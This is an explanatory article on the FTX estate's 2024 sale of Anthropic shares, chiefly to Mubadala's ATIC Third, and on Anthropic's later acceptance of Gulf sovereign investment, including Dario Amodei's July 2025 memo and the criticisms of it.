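# The Sale of FTX's Anthropic Shares to an Abu Dhabi Fund, and Anthropic's Position on Gulf Investment

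## The 2024 sale: who bought FTX's Anthropic shares and who was kept out

In 2021 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, the American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models. FTX, which its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, ran from the Bahamas, went bankrupt in November 2022. Court-supervised managers then took over the bankrupt companies (the FTX estate) and began selling their assets to repay creditors. In March 2024 the estate agreed to sell about two-thirds of its Anthropic shares for $884 million. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company (ATIC Third), which belongs to Mubadala. Mubadala is a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) of Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Anthropic had reportedly ruled out buyers from Saudi Arabia.

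None of the $884 million went to Anthropic, because this was a secondary sale, in which an existing shareholder sells its shares to someone else. In a primary investment, the company sells new shares and receives the money itself. Anthropic therefore had at most a say in who would replace FTX as a shareholder. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff only in July 2025 that the company would seek Gulf capital itself, as Oladimeji reported in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (2025).

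### How the shares came up for sale

FTX's money seems to have reached Anthropic in stages. DailyCoin's *FTX Cashes Out of Anthropic, Rakes in $800M Profit* dates the payments from October 2021 to April 2022 and describes them as customer deposits that Bankman-Fried had diverted. The original investment agreement is from 5 October 2021, with amendments in March and April 2022, which fits those dates. By early 2024 the stake was 7.84% of Anthropic, according to court documents that Reuters cited in *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*.

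Bankman-Fried gave up control on 11 November 2022 to John J. Ray III, a specialist in failed companies. Most of the group filed for bankruptcy in Delaware that day or three days later. In FTX's *Disclosure Statement for Debtors' Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization* (2024), written for creditors about to vote on the repayment plan, Ray's team said Bankman-Fried had spent billions of dollars of other people's money on, among other things, "bad or illiquid investments". The Anthropic stake was illiquid (hard to sell quickly), but it was not a bad investment. FTX had also paid over $1 billion in cash for four businesses that the estate tried to sell early on. LedgerX sold for $49.2 million. The best final bid for Embed was $1 million, and the estate wound it down instead.

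An attempt to sell the Anthropic stake in June 2023 failed after prolonged due diligence, according to FinanceFeeds' *Saudi and UAE investors blocked from FTX's Anthropic stake sale*. On 2 February 2024 the estate tried again, asking the court to approve a standing procedure for selling the shares in one block or several, privately or by auction. It argued that the price of AI companies changed too quickly for it to file a separate motion, with its own notice period, before every sale. According to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*, the estate also planned to work with Anthropic on the sale and to sell at "optimal and appropriate" times after Anthropic's own fundraising. Both sides had a reason to want the fundraising to come first, since Anthropic and a shareholder selling nearly 8% of it were likely to approach the same investors.

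Judge John Dorsey heard the motion on 22 February and approved it. The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic* reports one objection, from David Adler, a lawyer for some of the creditors, who wanted their rights to the proceeds preserved. The parties settled it by adding a sentence or so to the order. Andrew Dietderich, for FTX, told the court that the estate was "selling everything and putting the money in the bank", in accounts that did not separate the Anthropic proceeds from other money. The dispute was about who would get the money and did not involve foreign buyers.

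The purchase agreement dates the court's procedures order to 29 February, while FTX's disclosure statement dates it to 23 February. On 22 March the estate signed the agreement with 24 buyers and filed it. Anyone who objected had until 1 April, Blockworks reported in *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. Under the agreement, each buyer was to close separately, two business days after meeting its conditions, and either side could withdraw from a purchase that had not closed by 20 July. By 10 May the court had approved the sale and the estate had sold the shares, according to Coinspeaker's *FTX and Alameda Research Offload Over $97M Crypto in April* (2024). The approval, and probably the closings, therefore came between the start of April and 10 May.

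The estate sold its remaining shares, some 15 million, around the beginning of June 2024 at $30 each, for a little over $452 million. Bitcoinist named the venture capital firm G Squared as the top buyer, with 4.5 million shares for about $135 million. Over a dozen funds and investment companies bought the remainder. The two sales raised about $1.34 billion, nearly 2.7 times what FTX had paid. In its May 2024 disclosure statement, the estate projected that it would have $12.8 billion in cash by the time repayments began, so the Anthropic sales account for roughly a tenth of that. In the same statement, the estate forecast that customers would recover 118% to 142% of what FTX had owed them on the day it went bankrupt.

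### The buyers and the contract

Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024) sets out the terms of the March sale. Clifton Bay, the seller, is the FTX company that held the shares. It was formerly called Alameda Research Ventures, after Alameda Research, the trading firm that Bankman-Fried ran alongside the exchange. All 24 buyers agreed to pay $30.0045 a share. The following sums are that price multiplied by the number of shares.

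| Buyer | Shares | Payment | Part of the March sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIC Third (Mubadala) | 16,664,167 | $500.0 million | 56.6% |
| Jane Street, a trading firm | 3,332,833 | $100.0 million | 11.3% |
| Funds that Fidelity manages | 1,499,775 | $45.0 million | 5.1% |
| HOF Capital, an investment firm | 999,850 | $30.0 million | 3.4% |
| Twenty other buyers | 6,969,266 | $209.1 million | 23.7% |
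| Total | 29,465,891 | $884.1 million | 100% |

ATIC Third's payment comes to within two dollars of $500 million, so Mubadala evidently settled on a round sum and took as many shares as it would buy. FTX had paid the same amount for its whole stake. The list of buyers in the court file names Mubadala in brackets after ATIC Third. CoinDesk, as quoted in Slashdot's *FTX To Sell $884 Million of Anthropic Shares*, described ATIC Third as wholly owned by Mubadala. The twenty smaller buyers included the Ford Foundation, with about $5 million, and several vehicles that pool investors' money to buy shares in private companies.

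The estate sold the shares free of liens, so FTX's creditors could not later claim them from a buyer. But the bankruptcy court left in place the restrictions on transfer in securities law and in Anthropic's shareholder documents.

A buyer that had signed could still lose shares to a higher bidder. A bankruptcy seller has to get the best price it can for creditors, and section 4.2 let the estate keep soliciting offers until the judge approved the sale. If a new bidder offered more, the estate could make room by cutting the existing buyers' allotments, starting with whoever was paying least. All 24 buyers were paying the same price, so their allotments would have been cut in proportion, and ATIC Third would have lost the most shares. A buyer that stood to lose shares would get written notice and could raise its own price. Apparently no higher bid displaced anyone, since the reported proceeds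 in May were still $884 million and the second batch sold for practically the same price.

Each buyer took over FTX's old position as an investor. Under section 3.3, it accepted the existing shareholder documents, with all the "obligations and limitations" that had applied to the seller, as though it had signed them originally. The documents, listed in a schedule, are Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and bylaws, an investors' rights agreement, a voting agreement, and an agreement on rights of first refusal. ATIC Third could not use this contract to bargain for a board seat or special access to information. The buyers also acknowledged that the seller might know things about Anthropic that they did not, and gave up the right to sue over it. Each buyer signed a separate document with the estate and Anthropic to carry out the transfer. The filed contract mentions that document but does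 not reproduce its terms, so it does not show whether Anthropic asked anything further of ATIC Third or granted it anything.

Two clauses are relevant to the buyer's nationality, though neither mentions it. In section 2.2(b), every buyer warranted that its purchase needed no registration, filing, consent or approval under any law, apart from the court's order. This warranty was only a buyer's assurance to a seller, not an official finding. Under article 5, the sale could close once the estate had filed its notice of the sale, the judge had approved it, and both sides had kept their promises. The article did not require clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the government body that reviews foreign investments for national security risk.

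Under Section 7.1 of the contract, buyers taking at least half of the shares could make any decision that the contract required the buyers to make together. ATIC Third was taking 56.6%, so it could make these decisions alone, and the other 23 buyers could not make them without it. For instance, it could have agreed with the estate to call off the whole sale, or consented on every buyer's behalf to changes in the court's order. Amending the contract still required every party's signature. ATIC Third's powers under the clause applied only to the sale and ended with it. Its influence over Anthropic would depend on the votes and other rights that came with the shares.

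### How much of Anthropic Mubadala bought

Neither the contract nor the news reports on the sale give ATIC Third's holding as a percentage, but it can be estimated at about 3%. The estate sold 29.5 million shares in March and about 15 million more some two months later, for a total of roughly 44.5 million. If those shares were 7.84% of Anthropic, the company had about 568 million shares, and ATIC Third's 16.7 million were 2.9% of them.

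Valuations from the time roughly support the estimate. At $30.0045 a share, 568 million shares make Anthropic worth about $17 billion. Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024) cites valuations of $18.4 billion, from talks in late 2023, and $15 billion, from a February report in The Information. A $500 million holding would be 2.7% of the company at the higher valuation and 3.3% at the lower, and the estimate falls between those percentages. It could still be off by a few tenths of a percentage point, because preferred shares from different rounds may differ in value and the count behind the 7.84% may have left out some shares or options. The estimate also applies only to the spring of 2024, since the percentage would shrink whenever Anthropic issued new shares unless Mubadala bought more.

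### The exclusion of Saudi buyers

CNBC reported on 22 March 2024, the day the estate signed with ATIC Third, that Anthropic had ruled out taking Saudi money. According to The Block's summary, CNBC attributed this to people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that Anthropic's executives had cited national security. CNBC's sources also said that Mubadala was interested in buying. Reuters, The Block and The Decoder, in *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, all credited CNBC, so their coverage is not independent evidence. The claim that Anthropic refused Saudi money therefore depends on unnamed people, and the reason given depends on only one of them, though the court filing confirmed what they said about Mubadala.

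Anthropic may have been able to keep a buyer out of the sale even though it was not the seller. The Decoder, following CNBC, reported that the founders had the right to reject investors but were taking no part in the fundraising. CryptoRank named the founders as Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, and added that Anthropic did not plan to challenge other sovereign wealth funds, including Mubadala. The purchase agreement partly supports the claim about a right to reject investors. Its list of papers for each transfer includes Anthropic's consent to the sale and to the buyer becoming a shareholder, to the extent that the existing shareholder documents required it. Those documents included the right of first refusal agreement. Such a right typically lets a company or its investors buy shares on the terms an outsider has offered. However, the consent in the contract belongs to the company, and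 the contract does not give the two founders a personal veto.

This kind of power can be used without appearing in the court file. If Anthropic told the bankers early on which buyers it would refuse, a Saudi fund would have had little reason to bid, and the judge would have had nothing to rule on. The contract has no clause about Saudi Arabia or any other country.

A FinanceFeeds headline said that both Saudi and UAE investors were blocked from the sale, although the article itself named Mubadala as a possible backer. The headline was wrong about the UAE, since an Abu Dhabi fund is at the top of the list of buyers with a $500 million purchase.

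No public account explains why Abu Dhabi was acceptable and Saudi Arabia was not. "National security" is not a sufficient explanation, because a general worry about foreign governments owning part of an AI company would have ruled out Mubadala too. If CNBC's sources were right, Anthropic's executives saw some difference between the two states or their funds.

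## Anthropic's case for taking Gulf money while refusing Gulf control

When FTX's shares came up for sale, Anthropic only had to accept Mubadala as a shareholder. Sixteen months later, it decided to ask Gulf states for money itself. Amodei explained the decision to staff in a Slack message, which Oladimeji dates to 20 July 2025. WIRED obtained the message, and other outlets quoted from it.

Amodei was blunter about the downsides when writing to colleagues than Anthropic was in public. After the leak, a spokesperson sent a statement to the news site Benzinga, which added it to its article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Not 'Thrilled' About It*. The spokesperson wrote that Anthropic believed in "sharing the benefits of AI" and served the Middle East commercially in line with its usage policy. The quoted statement did not mention investors.

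### The argument of the July 2025 message

Amodei's case starts from the amount of money available. He put the capital in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. That was nearly thirty times the $3.5 billion Anthropic had raised in its latest round, in March 2025, and more than the company's $61.5 billion valuation in that round. The American Bazaar put Anthropic's expected revenue for that year at $4 billion.

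Amodei wrote that without Gulf capital it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier", meaning among the companies with the most capable models. Some competitors were already working with Gulf governments. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI had joined President Trump on a tour of the region in May 2025, while Anthropic's executives had stayed away (Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*). Amodei told staff that other AI companies typically thought they could place even their largest training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. He was referring to runs that would draw five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

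He called this a "race to the bottom" and said that the United States had failed to prevent it. He wrote that Anthropic would have preferred that no company take part, but because others were doing so, it was "stuck with it as an individual company" and needed to reduce its disadvantage by less objectionable means.

The argument also needs the premise that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier than with a competitor in its place. Anthropic's staff would probably have granted this, but someone who doubts it can agree with everything Amodei wrote about capital and still see no reason to accept the drawbacks of Gulf investment.

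Amodei acknowledged that the investments would enrich "dictators" and called this "a real downside". But he argued that a business would struggle to follow the rule that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success". A company with millions of customers and a long list of shareholders cannot check the character of everyone who gains from it. This is a good argument against an absolute rule, but a weaker one against a narrower rule, such as not seeking out authoritarian governments as investors. A company could follow that rule quite easily if it were willing to lose the money. Amodei's answer is that the loss would be too great, so this part of his case depends on his claim about the frontier.

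### Money without data centres

Amodei wanted only a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment from Gulf countries". The funds could profit from Anthropic's growth but would get no leverage over the company. Tangermann reports in *So Much for Ethical AI* that Amodei contrasted this with putting the hardware for advanced AI under authoritarian governments, which he thought dangerous. Amodei wrote that AI would probably be the most powerful technology in the world, and that such governments could use it "to gain military dominance or to gain leverage over democratic countries".

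The two arrangements do give a government different powers. A state with a large AI data centre on its territory can cut the power, seize the chips or try to copy the models running on them. It may also be able to demand computing time for its own projects. A fund with a small shareholding and no special rights can do none of this, though it can sell its shares or decline to buy more.

OpenAI has taken the course that Amodei rejected. It is a partner, along with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, in a campus that the local AI company G42 is developing in Abu Dhabi. Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*, puts the cost at about $30 billion and the planned computing power at up to five gigawatts. Stargate UAE accounts for one gigawatt of that. The first Nvidia chips for the campus arrived in May 2026.

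Amodei thought that even a purely financial stake would bring some influence. The "implicit promise of investing in future rounds" would give Gulf investors "some soft power" even if they demanded nothing, and Anthropic might then find it harder to refuse other requests. He also worried that the largest sums might come only with conditions. His plan was to find out how much Anthropic could raise without accepting any, "and then hold firm if they ask". The protection he described therefore depended partly on contract terms and partly on Anthropic's resolve at each later round, when it would again want money.

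He treated selling Claude in the region as a separate matter and called it "pure positive", with benefits for health and economic development, so long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its usage policy.

### The conflict with "Machines of Loving Grace"

In October 2024, nine months before the message, Amodei published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that AI-powered authoritarianism "seems too terrible to contemplate", so democracies had to "set the terms" on which powerful AI arrived. He thought they needed to do this both to avoid being overpowered by authoritarian states and to prevent human rights abuses inside those states.

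Amodei expected people to make the comparison. He predicted a "comms headache" and complained that the media were "always looking for hypocrisy" while understanding little of the substance. The rest of the message contains his answer to the charge of hypocrisy. He had warned about authoritarian control over AI, and shareholders without control do not set the terms. He had also wanted companies to stay out of the Gulf together, and he saw little point in Anthropic doing so alone once the others had gone in.

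The first half of this answer mostly holds. A person can consistently oppose giving a government AI hardware and still sell it a few per cent of a company. But profits from the shares can pay for hardware. The founding partners of MGX, the Abu Dhabi technology investment firm that became Anthropic's most prominent Gulf investor, include Mubadala and G42, which is building the campus. By November 2026 MGX had a paper gain on its Anthropic shares equal to about two-thirds of what the campus will cost. This probably matters less than it seems, because Abu Dhabi was shorter of chips than of money, so extra money would add less to its AI capability. Amodei himself said the region had $100 billion or more to invest, whereas the campus received its first advanced chips only in the spring of 2026.

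The answer on human rights is weaker. Amodei argued in his essay that democracies should set the terms partly to prevent abuses inside authoritarian countries. Selling shares to those countries' governments does nothing to prevent abuses, and the soft power he described could make Anthropic slower to criticise the governments. The usage policy is the only safeguard he mentioned that applies to how people in the region use Claude.

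The second half of the answer, about acting alone, could justify too much. If competitors' dealings in the Gulf are a reason to take Gulf money, they are also a reason to build data centres there, since Amodei believed his competitors gained a great deal from doing so. He rejected data centres because he thought they were much more dangerous than taking money. That is a reasonable judgement, but Anthropic could revise it if the company fell further behind.

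A report soon suggested that it might be doing so. In October 2025 Amodei toured the Middle East and met officials from G42. Investing.com's *Anthropic in funding talks with Abu Dhabi’s MGX, others in Middle East* (2025), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, described Anthropic as working to secure computing capacity in the region for its products. Renting capacity to serve nearby customers is different from building a data centre or training new models there, so Anthropic could have done it without breaking the letter of the July message, though it would still have put Claude on hardware inside a Gulf state. No deal seems to have followed. When Anthropic listed its large new computing agreements in May 2026, the suppliers were Amazon, Google with Broadcom, and SpaceX.

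Amodei continued to warn publicly about authoritarian AI. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he wrote in an essay that Axios covered in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), in a passage about governments that singled out China. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic announced a funding round co-led by MGX.

### What the Gulf funds bought

The first Gulf fund to invest was the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic was already in discussions with it by mid-August 2025, less than four weeks after the message, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nears Funding at $170 Billion Valuation* (2025). Anthropic then expected to raise $3 billion to $5 billion. In early September it raised $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation and named QIA as a "significant" investor. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) called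 Middle Eastern sovereign wealth a source of capital that Anthropic had "previously ignored". That is right about primary investments, since Mubadala had bought its shares from the FTX estate, not from Anthropic.

The talks with MGX began soon afterwards. Amodei met representatives of the firm, including its chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, on his October tour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Held Funding Talks With MGX During Mideast Tour* (2025). MGX is close to the UAE's government, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser, as Semafor noted in *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

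On 12 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led the round, and MGX was one of five co-leaders. QIA invested again. Anthropic did not disclose how much either Gulf fund paid. Two days earlier, Bloomberg Law's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) had cited people familiar with the talks as saying that MGX was discussing an investment of "hundreds of millions of dollars". If MGX paid that much, it supplied at most about 3% of the round.

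MGX invested again in May, when Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. In a social media post that The National (2026) quoted, MGX said it was excited to keep supporting Anthropic's safety research, computing capacity and products. QIA may have invested too. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that it did, but Anthropic (2026) did not name it among the significant investors. Both accounts could be right if QIA bought a smaller amount this time.

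Anthropic then went public on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 界面. MGX bought more shares in the offering. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, its whole holding had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion, an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). A gain of that size would make MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional shareholders, excluding founders and strategic investors.

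| Date | Anthropic raised | Valuation or share price | Gulf buyers | What they paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA | Not disclosed |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX (co-leader), QIA | Not disclosed; MGX was discussing hundreds of millions of dollars |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX; QIA, according to Zawya | Not disclosed |
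| November 2026 | $81.3 billion | $83 a share | MGX | Not disclosed |

These purchases help in judging Amodei's claim about the frontier. Anthropic raised $108 billion from dozens of investors, including the Gulf funds, in the three private rounds. If the February estimate for MGX is typical, Anthropic could have replaced the Gulf money fairly easily. But Amodei could not have known in July 2025 how eager other investors would become, and the Gulf funds may have invested much more in the rounds without estimates. The downside he conceded is clearer, since a firm chaired by a senior member of the UAE's government had made about $20 billion on paper.

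MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, and it co-led a $122 billion round for OpenAI, so Anthropic is only part of its investment in frontier AI companies. Its spokesperson said that buying Anthropic shares over several rounds had kept its average entry valuation attractive.

### Whether MGX holds the former FTX shares

MGX already had a stake in Anthropic before the February 2026 round. Varghese says so, and Bloomberg's sources described the new money as adding to an existing commitment. Mubadala is a founding partner of MGX, so the earlier stake could be the block that its subsidiary ATIC Third bought from the FTX estate. MGX could also have bought shares from other holders, or in an earlier round.

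No source says which. UAE Preferred's *MGX Co-Leads $30 Billion Anthropic Funding Round* (2026) comes closest, stating that MGX's investment "builds on" Mubadala's of 2024. That could mean that MGX took over the shares, or only that another Abu Dhabi investor had invested earlier. EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic* suggests otherwise, calling QIA the only known Middle Eastern backer before February 2026, but it overlooks Mubadala's purchase.

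The size of MGX's gain is a clue, though not a conclusive one. If MGX had spent only $1 billion, all of it in February 2026, Anthropic's value would have had to reach about $8 trillion for MGX to gain $20 billion. So MGX either owned a large block of cheap shares or spent far more in 2026 than Bloomberg's sources had expected. ATIC Third's shares would fit the first explanation. They cost $500 million and were about 2.9% of Anthropic in the spring of 2024. After the new shares issued in the four private rounds from March 2025 to May 2026, they would have been about 2.2% of the company, worth some $21 billion at the May valuation.

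The estimate is probably too high because it ignores shares that Anthropic issued in other ways, such as to staff. It also cannot show whether Mubadala kept its shares, sold them or passed them to MGX, or at what price. The source of MGX's earlier stake is therefore unknown. This matters to Amodei's case because Anthropic received nothing from the sale of FTX's shares. If those shares produced most of MGX's gain, most of Abu Dhabi's profit came from a purchase that did not help Anthropic stay at the frontier.

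### Saudi money since 2024

In the July 2025 message, Amodei named the UAE and Qatar as the places where Anthropic would seek investment. He mentioned Saudi Arabia only as a place where other companies were willing to train their models. Three months later, his tour included Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, where he met political and business leaders. Investing.com described the visits as a way to build relationships. Its headline mentions funding talks with others in the Middle East besides MGX, but the article names no Saudi fund.

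There is no sign that Saudi investment followed. Anthropic named no Saudi fund among its leading or significant investors in February or May 2026, and Semafor's June 2026 survey of Gulf stakes in the leading AI developers lists no Saudi stake in Anthropic. Saudi Arabia's stake was in xAI, through a $3 billion investment in February by Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain's holding became SpaceX shares when xAI and SpaceX merged. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, so it now pays a company that a Saudi state-backed firm partly owns.

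Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly whether the reported 2024 exclusion still stands, or why it would apply to Saudi Arabia but not to Abu Dhabi or Qatar. The investor lists include only the larger investors and do not show who put money into the listed funds, so a small or indirect Saudi holding is possible. Since the flotation, a Saudi fund has also been able to buy Anthropic's shares on the open market without asking the company.

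## The objections: too much Gulf money, or too little cooperation

Anthropic has taken money from Gulf funds but has kept its data centres out of the region. Some critics think it should have refused the money too. American officials and OpenAI want US companies to work much more closely with Gulf governments and to build data centres there. They were mostly defending their own agreements rather than criticising Anthropic, but their arguments also count against its position. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "vociferously pushed" against large data centres in the Middle East, in a message quoted in WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*.

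### Profits for repressive governments

A government that profits from Anthropic's growth has more to spend on everything it does, including repression. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) says that in 2025 a UAE court upheld the convictions of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents tried in the country's second-largest mass trial. It also describes invasive surveillance at home and abroad that has led to widespread self-censorship.

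MGX has a closer connection to surveillance than most state funds. Its chairman, the national security adviser Sheikh Tahnoon, also chairs G42. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) cites Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group, whose 2020 investigation linked Tahnoon and G42 to the messaging app ToTok. The New York Times had reported in 2019 that the Emirati government was using the app to spy on people. A former G42 engineer later told WIRED that AI analysed all of the app's voice, video and text chats for anything the government found suspicious. G42 declined to comment to The Intercept.

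A defender of Anthropic can answer that Abu Dhabi could afford all this years before it owned any Anthropic shares. MGX's paper gain of about $20 billion is large, but the UAE has said it will invest $1.4 trillion in the United States alone. If Anthropic had refused the money, Abu Dhabi would have missed a good investment but could still have monitored its citizens. This is a fairly strong reply about consequences, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks enriching such a government is wrong whatever the effect.

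Sales of Claude to Gulf companies may matter more here than their shares in Anthropic. The Intercept examined internet address records and found that G42 and MGX had both set up their systems to let staff use Anthropic's tools. The records do not show what staff used the tools for, which may have been ordinary office work. But if G42 ever used Claude for surveillance, Anthropic would have to enforce its usage policy against a company whose chairman also chairs one of Anthropic's larger shareholders.

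Another worry is that these investments protect the UAE from criticism. Tech Policy Press' *How the UAE Is Betting Big on AI* argues that as allies' AI plans come to depend on the UAE, they will become less willing to press it on issues such as its involvement in Sudan's civil war. That seems plausible for governments, but an Emirati stake in one company can add only a little to ties that already include defence.

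The Gulf Centre for Human Rights is more concerned about technology. It warns that investment in the Saudi company Humain, without checks on its human rights effects, will further restrict online activism. It also wants strong export controls on surveillance tools. Anthropic also wants to keep AI hardware from authoritarian governments, so on this point it is closer to the rights group than to OpenAI.

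### Trust and precedent

In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic wrote that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the UAE resembles China in its use of AI for surveillance. He generally supports the limits on chip exports to China that Anthropic wants, but he thinks Abu Dhabi's stake in the company suggests that its opposition to authoritarianism is more "a cynical policy position" than a conviction. In his view, AI companies talk about national security because it encourages Washington to regulate them lightly.

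The objection applies to more than China policy. Anthropic asks governments, customers and its own staff to trust that it will keep to its principles even when doing so hurts its business. Outsiders cannot see how it weighs such decisions, but they know it avoided seeking Gulf money until its competitors had gained an advantage from the region. They may expect it to compromise on its other principles in similar circumstances.

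Amodei answered the charge of hypocrisy by saying that Anthropic had wanted a rule for everyone. That is reasonable, since someone who wants a higher tax on everybody can still pay today's rate. But his answer does less to restore trust, because it implies that Anthropic may show restraint only as long as its rivals do.

A better reply would be evidence that Anthropic has held out even when doing so hurt the company. The Intercept mentions one possible example, Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon, though it describes the dispute as good marketing. Another is Anthropic's position on where it trains its models. Its spokesperson Christopher Nulty told WIRED that the supply chain for frontier AI "should be on American soil", and Anthropic has announced no data centre in the Gulf since.

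The objection about precedent follows from Amodei's own "race to the bottom" argument. Each company that gives in makes it harder for the others to refuse, and Anthropic's decision did the same.

However, few leading companies were still refusing Gulf money by then. MGX had backed Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project, in January 2025, and OpenAI announced its Abu Dhabi site in May. Anthropic's refusal had not stopped either deal. Its change of course probably mattered more to smaller developers, which could no longer point to it as a leading company that did without Gulf money, though they may have gained an example of one that accepts the money without building anything in return.

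### The missing reason for excluding Saudi Arabia

Semafor wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had at first ruled out the whole region's money "on national security and moral grounds". But CNBC's 2024 report concerned only Saudi Arabia, and it came out while Mubadala was buying Anthropic shares. If moral grounds played a part, they are hard to reconcile with accepting Abu Dhabi's money, given the trials and surveillance that Human Rights Watch describes there.

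Links to China do not clearly distinguish Saudi Arabia from the UAE either. According to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, Huawei's cloud business helps the Saudi government, while the UAE's main platform for government services relies on the cloud of Tencent, another Chinese company.

Anthropic's defenders could point out that Washington now also distinguishes between the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In July 2026 the Commerce Department eased export controls for the UAE, citing the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American operations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment. But this happened more than two years after the FTX sale, and in November 2025 the department had approved chips for companies in both countries. The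 eased controls also applied only to the UAE, so they cannot explain why Anthropic accepted investment from Qatar.

Anthropic may have had a good reason for the exclusion that it could not publish without insulting a government or revealing something confidential, so its silence is not evidence of a bad reason. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the exclusion followed a rule, or whether the same rule would apply to the next fund that asks to invest.

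### The case for fuller partnership

OpenAI's argument begins with an exchange, described in its *Introducing Stargate UAE*, in which the company and its partners build a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi and the UAE invests in Stargate sites in the United States. OpenAI says the cluster could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) criticises American policy but accepts that the Gulf has cheap energy. It estimates that before the 2026 war with Iran, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE, slightly less than the two years it took in the United States.

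The war has weakened this argument. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Just Security modelled a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in building costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the investment. Under those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. Energy may also be a constraint. At full capacity, the planned campus would use about a quarter as much energy as the whole country does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

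A company can raise Gulf money without building there, as Anthropic has. But Gulf investors might offer more to closer partners, as Amodei feared. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, says that funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

American officials put more weight on China. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, argued in July 2025 that Huawei would fill the gap if American technology stayed out. "We don't want to create demand for Huawei," he said (The National, 2025). In Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025), OpenAI's Chris Lehane similarly hopes to lead "as many countries as possible onto the U.S. rails". The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the country with the most computing power will lead in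 AI, so the United States needs capacity overseas to stay ahead of China.

Critics reply that the Gulf states will not choose a side and are "always going to be hedging their bets", as an analyst named Goodrich says in Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025). Sacks called fears that chips would reach China through the UAE "bogus". He argued that Iran would not be bombing the UAE's data centres if they were serving China, according to *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026). This is weak evidence, because Iran was retaliating against countries that host American forces, regardless of who was renting their computers. Another White House official, Michael Kratsios, said that racks of chips weigh tonnes and are hard to smuggle. That is a better argument, but a Chinese company could use the chips remotely by renting computing time.

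Even if Sacks is right about Huawei, his argument gives Anthropic little reason to build in the Gulf. The UAE already has OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia as partners and is unlikely to turn to Chinese technology just because one more American company stays away.

The remaining argument is that Washington can make access conditional. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). At Davos in January 2026, Sacks described the approach as "trust but verify" (The National, 2026). Lawfare suggests asking for more, such as replacing Chinese cloud services with American ones. *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, allows that the 2025 deals might be good if their security arrangements are strong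 and last, but argues that the public arguments for the deals make them look worse.

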